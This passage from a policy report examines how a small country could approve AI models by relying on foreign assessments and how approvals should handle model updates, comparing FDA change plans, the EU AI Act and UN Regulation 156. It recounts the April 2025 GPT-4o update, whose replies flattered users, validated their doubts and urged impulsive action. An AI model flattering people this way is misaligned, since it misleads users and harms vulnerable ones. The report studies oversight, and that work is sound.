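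3. Obtain the full report, including failed tests and the conditions of each test. Under a WHO procedure for sharing assessments of medicines, manufacturers decide whether to allow it (WHO (2018)). Z can make that consent a condition of applying. It would also need a confidentiality agreement with the reference authority. The Caribbean system signed one with PAHO in December 2020 that covers non-public information about medicines (PAHO (2021)).

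4. Test only what is local. The international joint tests found that safeguards vary with the language, so the officials translate dangerous requests into Z's main language and see whether the model refuses them. If it refuses all of 300 independent requests, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 1 per cent of the time on requests of that kind. That is enough to reveal safeguards that barely work in the language, but not to rule out rare failures. The officials also check whether the model gives correct answers about Z's election rules and emergency services. They ask the power company and hospitals whether they run software that the report shows the model can break into.

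5. Decide, within a fixed time such as the Caribbean system's 60 days. The reference report helps Z estimate the probability of serious harm, but Z applies its own threshold, since its losses may be larger than the reference country's. It can approve the model, refuse it or approve it for certain uses only. Its written reasons should identify which findings came from abroad, so that officials can quickly find every decision that rests on a report that later proves wrong.

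6. Keep a power to suspend. Z's approval should lapse or come up for urgent review if a reference authority withdraws its own. Preston and colleagues think even the smallest state needs someone whose job is to receive reports of harm from medicines, and the same goes for AI. A mistranslated dosage in a local language may never come to the attention of a foreign authority.

### Where the procedure would fail today

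Z could not complete the third step, because no authority publishes full assessments of frontier models. The EU's AI Office receives developers' reports but does not approve models, the American framework is secret, and China's tests mostly concern content. Other governments often lack the information too. In the mapping study, fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment required anyone to share the result with a named authority. Most provisions on evaluation named a kind of test but set no standard for passing.

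WHO's definition of reliance also covers "any other authoritative information", so Z could start with the British institute's published findings, METR's reviews and the developers' own reports. These would be better than nothing, but METR's reviewers thought worse of Anthropic's monitoring after they saw examples missing from the public report, and Z would not see such examples. With so little evidence, Z would be wise to approve a model only for limited uses in which mistakes are easy to notice and correct.

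The developer's home state might also forbid it to share the report. It is still unclear whether the American framework stops developers from giving other governments access to their models. If it does, a developer that helped Z could break its commitments to Washington, even if Z promised confidentiality. Z could instead turn to British or European testers if they had examined the same version. The mapping study, drawing on Iradukunda, suggests that a country could also borrow the EU's capacity by recording serious incidents in the categories of the EU's code of practice and sending them to the AI Office, which can demand information from developers and restrict their models. This would help only after harm had occurred, and the EU would decide which cases to pursue.

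Developers may not bother to apply in such a small market. If 10,000 people in Z would each pay 240 dollars a year for a model, sales there would be 2.4 million dollars a year. No developer would spend 5 million dollars on a full application for that market, but one might well spend 50,000 to send Z an existing report and answer some questions. Drug makers sometimes stay out of small markets because applying costs too much relative to sales. Preston and colleagues warn that importers may be unable or unwilling to meet stricter standards, which can reduce the supply of medicines. A small state should therefore ask for documents that already exist and accept them in a major language.

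Several small states could share an office, as the Caribbean states do. This would spread the cost and give developers one place to apply. It would add only limited bargaining power, because even the Caribbean system covers just 17 million people, about 4 per cent of the EU's population. That system spread slowly, which suggests that member states should change their laws at the start so that they can act quickly on a recommendation. An AI office would need public money or fees from many companies, since a grant from one large developer would compromise it.

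Finally, a country that relies on another authority copies its mistakes, as European regulators did with the 737 MAX. It can also copy a sound decision but leave out the conditions that made it sound. *The therapeutic futility paradox* describes how Ecuador automatically registers drugs that major foreign agencies approved, including those approved early on the condition that the maker carry out further studies. Ecuador does not reproduce that monitoring. According to *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products*, the rule covers only active ingredients on the national list of essential medicines, so it may be narrower in practice. If a reference authority approves an AI model on condition that the developer report every month, Z should require the same reports.

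Requiring two foreign approvals would reduce copied errors only if the second authority did more than accept the first one's tests. Z should therefore ask each reference authority which tests it ran itself.

### Governing use instead of models

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that states without a frontier developer should mostly avoid regulating the models themselves. The mapping study summarises his two 2026 essays as arguing that these states' laws never had much influence over frontier development, and that trying to gain it has become counterproductive. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically difficult. International agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Leicht also expects these states to suffer much of the disruption from AI and receive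 few of the gains. He concludes that they can achieve more by governing how people and organisations use AI.

Public purchasing is one way to do this. Leicht distinguishes between requiring evidence from every supplier and favouring domestic suppliers. He thinks favouring domestic suppliers would lead to protectionism and leave these countries further behind. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to show that their systems have passed certain checks, and it binds only companies that want to sell to the government. None of the 101 documents in the mapping study favours domestic suppliers.

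According to the mapping study, most of these states already do what Leicht recommends. Their rules mainly concern public offices, online platforms, banks and other users of AI. Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 ban a use and 24 ban a capability. Regulators in these fields can also act quickly. For example, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance on AI that is not formally law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

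But rules on use have gaps. An authority can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it, whereas it can test a model for a dangerous capability before release. Developers also determine some risks when they train a model, such as whether it can produce sexual images of children. Supervisors who apply older rules to AI may also miss a serious failure. For example, a bank might have to report a data breach or a suspicious payment, but not an AI failure that causes neither.

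Leicht is probably right that a small state cannot make a frontier developer change its model, and a national ban would not keep the model from criminals. But a small state can combine approving models with governing their use. Z could use the six steps to draw up a list of approved models and require its ministries, hospitals and banks to choose from it. It already has power over those organisations, so it would not need a developer's cooperation to enforce the list. It would still need the assessment reports, which buyers can ask for in their contracts. If several small countries asked for the same report, developers would have more reason to provide it.

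## What happens to an approval when the model is updated

A country's list of approved models is useful only while those models stay the same, and developers change them often. An approval law therefore has to specify which changes need a new approval decision.

### What can change

The most obvious way to change a model is to change its parameters, through a new training run or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). The developer can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, or loosen or tighten the filters that block dangerous requests. Connecting the model to new tools can let a chatbot that could only explain how to send money send it. The developer can also change inference settings, such as how long the model may reason before answering. With more time, a model with the same parameters may solve a hacking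 task that it failed in the official test.

Country Z's officials earlier used a hash of the parameters to identify a downloaded model. Such a hash would reveal a change to the parameters, but not to the prompt, tools, filters or settings.

Changes that are harmless on their own can also affect one another. Ten changes make 45 possible pairs, and few developers would test every pair separately.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

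A routine update can pass a developer's tests and still go wrong, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model in about a year. This update combined several changes, including a new training reward for answers similar to ones that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from flattering people.

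The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, but the company's pre-release checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI decided to trust the good results and launch.

OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o reached all users on 25 April. The new version's replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to mitigate it. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

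This is OpenAI's own account, but the company admits enough mistakes to make it credible. An authority that relied on the same tests would probably have approved the update. It could have required a sycophancy test, but only if it had thought of one. It might not have known there was anything to test, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The company has since concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and added sycophancy tests.

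The repair is as relevant to approval as the mistake, because OpenAI reduced the harm within hours by changing the prompt. A rule that required approval for every new prompt would have delayed that change.

### Approving every change again

The simplest rule is to treat each changed model as a new product, so that the certificate always describes what people are using. American medical device law starts from a milder version of this rule. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, expects it to stay largely the same, and generally requires a further submission when the maker needs to change it. For most devices, though, makers need a new clearance only for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for major changes in intended use.

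The FDA has kept this review for AI software. According to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, the agency recently refused to exempt programs that help doctors find abnormalities in medical images, and indicated that it prefers to handle updates through advance plans.

For AI models, the main weakness of full reapproval is that it delays good changes as much as bad ones. A developer that has to wait a month for each decision will probably save up its security fixes and submit them together, which leaves users exposed in the meantime. An exception for emergencies would help, but the authority would have to check afterwards that each emergency was real.

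### The FDA's change control plans

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get approval for future changes along with the device. In 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to accept such plans. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes how these three-part plans work for devices that use AI, and the August 2025 version keeps the same parts.

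First, the maker states which specific changes it intends to make, how often it expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same update or some hospitals will get their own. Second, it sets out a protocol for each change, covering the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, the test results the new version must achieve, and how it will inform users and monitor the device. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA recommends a short list of changes that the maker can test. If the two sides cannot agree on the plan, the FDA may approve the device without it.

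One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original version. If a retrained version meets these conditions, the maker can release it without a new submission. But if the retrained software can also predict an emergency before it starts, the maker needs a new submission before advertising that ability, because the plan did not cover it.

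Comparing each new version with the original keeps small losses from adding up. If each update is allowed to lose one percentage point of sensitivity relative to the previous version, ten updates could lose ten points. If the same limit applies relative to the original, the total loss cannot exceed one point.

The maker must also follow its protocol. In another example, the plan covers a change to software that recommends ventilator settings, but the maker has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it promised. It would then probably need a new submission. A maker that releases a significant change outside the plan risks having its devices seized.

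Few makers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan. The researchers suspect barriers that nobody has identified. Some makers may not expect to change their devices much. The researchers found all four elements they looked for in 72 per cent of the plans. For the rest, a foreign regulator could not learn everything it would want to know about the permitted changes from public documents.

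Regulators have begun to align their approaches to change control plans. MHRA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* presents five principles that the American, British and Canadian regulators agreed on. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finished its own guidance, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which covers all medical software. The guidance assumes that the intended use stays the same, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The FDA's guidance for devices without AI was still a draft in September.

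The assumption about intended use is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single use. Doctors will not rely on the alarm software's new ability if the maker does not advertise it. But if a new version of a chatbot turns out to be good at hacking, users will discover this even if the developer never mentions it. A plan for such a model would therefore need to set limits on what the model can do and require a new review whenever a test shows that an update has crossed one.

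The FDA has not settled how to treat devices built on someone else's general-purpose model. In August 2026 it asked for comments on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that such devices may change through updates to the underlying model, so a device could behave differently even if its maker changed nothing. The agency's paper discusses a file about the underlying model, but submitting one would not authorise the model for use in any device (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so experience with change plans so far comes from much narrower software.

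### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act. A change to the purpose for which the system was assessed also counts.

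Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If the company said in its first assessment that it would retrain the software on applications in Polish, and it does so as planned, it needs no new assessment. Unplanned retraining is a substantial change if it leaves the software no longer accurate enough to meet the Act's requirements. Deciding to sell the software for choosing which employees to dismiss is also a substantial change.

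For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43(4) does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but providers assess most high-risk systems themselves. No authority then reviews the planned changes in advance, so a provider has a reason to describe them as broadly as it can. If a notified body issued the certificate, the provider must report changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

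The 2026 amendments postponed these assessments, so providers and notified bodies have little experience of where the line falls.

A developer's own later versions of a general-purpose model count as the same model, so the Commission's one-third guideline matters only for other companies that modify it. If a model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, another company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than 10^25 operations. If that company cannot know or estimate the original training compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the threshold for the most capable models, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

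Few companies modify models on that scale, as the Commission acknowledged. Fine-tuning with 10^22 operations would use about 0.03 per cent of the original computation, but could still remove many of a model's safeguards. The guideline reasonably spares small companies from duties meant for large developers, but it is a poor way to decide whether a changed model needs new tests.

### Software updates under UN Regulation No. 156

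Carmakers also send software updates over the internet. UN Regulation No. 156, under the 1958 Agreement, has covered these updates since 2021. It requires an authority to check the maker's update procedures as well as the car.

The authority first audits the maker's software update management system. The maker must show that it can determine which cars an update is for, whether the update is compatible with them, and whether it affects safety or anything an authority approved. It must also check whether the update adds or switches on a function the car did not have at approval. If the maker passes, it gets a certificate that lasts up to three years.

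A car carries a software identification number for each relevant regulation, such as the one on steering. If a change to the steering software requires an extension of the approval or a new one, the maker must change the number. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with the approval. A radio update does not change the steering number, so two cars with the same steering number may run different radio software. This works because a radio update should not affect the steering. But an AI model uses the same parameters to produce medical advice, computer code and conversation, so a developer that retrains the model to be friendlier may also change its medical advice.

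The regulation also requires that a car be able to return to its earlier software or reach a safe state if an update fails to install. That requirement would not have helped with the GPT-4o update, which installed successfully.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) lists 97 existing UN regulations that the vehicle forum might amend in June 2026, and No. 156 is not among them. The Commission did ask member states to support changes to the document on how to interpret the software update rules. For automated driving systems, the drafting group has yet to work out the thresholds at which an update needs a new decision.

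### Forty changes in thirty markets

Suppose 30 countries have approved a model, each through its own authority. Over the next year, the developer makes 40 changes. Thirty alter prompts or filters, eight are fine-tuning, and two are new training runs. Reviewing a prompt or filter change takes two assessor-days, reviewing a fine-tuning change takes 30, and reviewing a new training run takes 150, the same as the full review assumed earlier.

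Under full reapproval, all 40 changes need a decision.

Under a rule like Regulation No. 156, the number of changes that need a decision depends on what the certificate lists. If it names the parameters and the main filters, all ten changes that involve fine-tuning or a new training run need a decision, because they replace the parameters. If five of the other changes alter a named filter, the total is 15.

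Now suppose the developer has an FDA-style plan that covers all the prompt and filter changes and six of the eight fine-tuning rounds. The other two rounds add abilities the plan did not mention, and no plan covers the new training runs, so four changes in total need a decision.

Suppose all 30 countries apply the EU AI Act's rule, and the product is a high-risk system with one stated purpose and a certificate from a notified body. The provider foresaw the same 36 changes, so those need no new assessment. Of the other four, one is a round of fine-tuning that affects neither compliance nor the stated purpose, so three need a new assessment. If the product is instead a general-purpose model, the Act requires no approval, so none of the changes needs a new assessment.

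| Rule | Changes that need a decision | Reviews in 30 countries | Assessor-days in 30 countries | Assessor-days if one authority decides for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reapproval | 40 | 1,200 | 18,000 | 600 |
| Regulation No. 156 approach | 15 | 450 | 16,500 | 550 |
| FDA-style plan | 4 | 120 | 10,800 | 360 |
| AI Act, high-risk system | 3 | 90 | 9,900 | 330 |
| AI Act, general-purpose model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

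The plan removes 90 per cent of the reviews but only 40 per cent of the work, because the large changes still need a review. Recognition saves much more work. One authority reviewing all 40 changes for everyone would need 600 assessor-days, while 30 authorities each using the plan would need 10,800 in total.

The plan mainly reduces waiting. With 40 changes a year, a new one arrives about every nine days. If each review took 30 days, three or four changes would always be waiting under full reapproval, whereas the plan would let 36 of the 40 go out immediately. Full reapproval would also take up nearly all the time of Country Z's three officials, who have 660 working days a year between them, on this one model.

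The result depends heavily on whether authorities allow a plan to cover fine-tuning. If they do not, ten changes need a decision instead of four, and the work rises to 16,200 assessor-days, nearly as much as under full reapproval. The table also leaves out the time to review the plan itself and to audit the developer's update procedures. If each of the 30 authorities ran its own audit every three years, the developer would face ten audits a year.

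### One certificate, several versions

These figures assume that all 30 authorities classify each change the same way, which is unlikely given how much the American and European rules already differ. For most devices, the FDA's test is whether an unplanned change *could* significantly affect safety or effectiveness, while the AI Act's test is whether it *does* affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. If an unplanned retraining left all of a model's test results unchanged, a regulator using the American test might still require a new submission, while one using the European test might not.

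Suppose countries X and Y both approve version 1 of a model in January. In March the developer fine-tunes it into version 2. X considers this a minor change, but Y wants a review that will take 60 days. X's users move to version 2 and Y's stay on version 1. In April the developer finds a security flaw in both versions and fixes it in version 3, which builds on version 2. Y's users cannot get the fix until Y finishes its review, unless the developer makes a separate repair for version 1. Both countries' registers still show the model as approved in January.

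Other countries may be misled as well. If country Z relies on reports from both X and Y, it may wrongly think that two authorities have examined the same product. An incident report from X may concern a fault that Y's users could never encounter.

When 30 authorities assess the same change, small differences in judgement can make unanimity unlikely. If each independently has a 95 per cent chance of classifying a certain change as minor, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. For nearly four out of five such changes, at least one authority would disagree. Real authorities influence one another, so they would probably agree more often.

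The developer could avoid the problem by holding back each update until the slowest authority had decided. Users everywhere would then wait for that authority, even for security fixes. Or the developer could keep several versions running, which costs more and means repairing each one when it finds a flaw.

### Version codes and shared notices

A certificate for an AI model should identify everything the authority tested. The developer could list the hash of the parameters, the system prompt, the filters, the tools and the inference settings, and compute a single code from the whole list. The code would change if any item did. A second number, like the one in cars, could change only when an update needed a new approval decision. A hospital could then use the second number to check whether its model still had approval, and an investigator could use the code to identify which version had given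 a dangerous answer.

The code would have to come with each answer, because developers often run two versions at once to see which users prefer. OpenAI did this before the April update. An approval law would also have to specify whether a developer may test an unapproved version on a few people, as drug makers do in trials. The authority cannot check whether a code is correct when the model runs on the developer's servers, so it would need penalties for false codes.

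A developer planning a change could send one notice to all authorities at once. The notice would contain the old and new codes, a description of the change, a proposed classification and the test results for both versions. In the example, the developer would send 40 notices a year, each to 30 authorities. The authorities could have 14 days to comment, as authorities do before some cybersecurity approvals for cars, and less time for urgent repairs.

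Authorities would still need a rule for disagreements over how to classify an update. If the strictest classification applied everywhere, one cautious or hostile government could delay every update. If the first authority's classification applied everywhere, developers would look for a lenient one. A reasonable compromise would be to have one lead authority classify each change for all of them, but let any other authority keep its users on the old version for a limited time, say 60 days. The developer would have to keep that version running and fix its security flaws. Different versions could still coexist, but every authority would know which countries had which version and for how long.

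### Repeating the tests after release

Authorities also need a way to detect changes that the developer has not reported or has wrongly called minor. They could regularly test the model with the same secret questions through ordinary customer accounts.

Suppose an approved model wrongly answers 1 per cent of dangerous requests, and an update raises this to 3 per cent. An authority sends the updated model 300 such requests and investigates if it answers seven or more. This test would catch the change about 80 per cent of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 3 per cent of the time when nothing had changed. With 1,000 requests and a threshold of 18, it would catch the change about 99 per cent of the time, with false alarms in about 1 per cent of cases. A small authority could afford this, especially if software grades most of the answers.

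Repeated tests find only the problems someone has written a test for. They would have missed the flattery in GPT-4o, which OpenAI noticed by watching how people used the model and what they said about it. Authorities should therefore collect complaints too, and add a test whenever a complaint reveals a problem the old tests missed.

### Who can order a rollback

OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o voluntarily. An approval system also has to deal with a developer that refuses to restore an old version or sees nothing wrong with the new one.

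The 1958 Agreement for vehicles suggests part of an answer. Each authority could order the developer to stop serving a version in its own country, while only the authority that approved the version could withdraw it everywhere. But carmakers normally get three months to correct a fault, which would be far too long for a model with hundreds of millions of users. An AI agreement would need an emergency procedure that took hours, followed by a proper review in which the developer could challenge the order.

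Two authorities could also give conflicting orders. Y might order the developer to restore version 1 because version 2 encourages vulnerable people to harm themselves, while X forbids version 1 because of its security flaw. The developer can obey both if it can serve different versions in different countries. Otherwise, it might have to withdraw the model from one of them. The developer's home government would probably prevail, since it has the most power over the company.

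A rollback works only if the developer still has the old version ready to run, with its prompt, filters and settings. In its guidance, the FDA asks device makers whether they have criteria and a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, and an AI authority could make such a plan a condition of approval. The old version should also keep its approval for a while after its successor arrives, so that the developer can go back to it without a new decision. Nobody can roll back published weights, because people keep their own copies. An authority would therefore have to review each new set of weights before publication, however small the developer says the change is.
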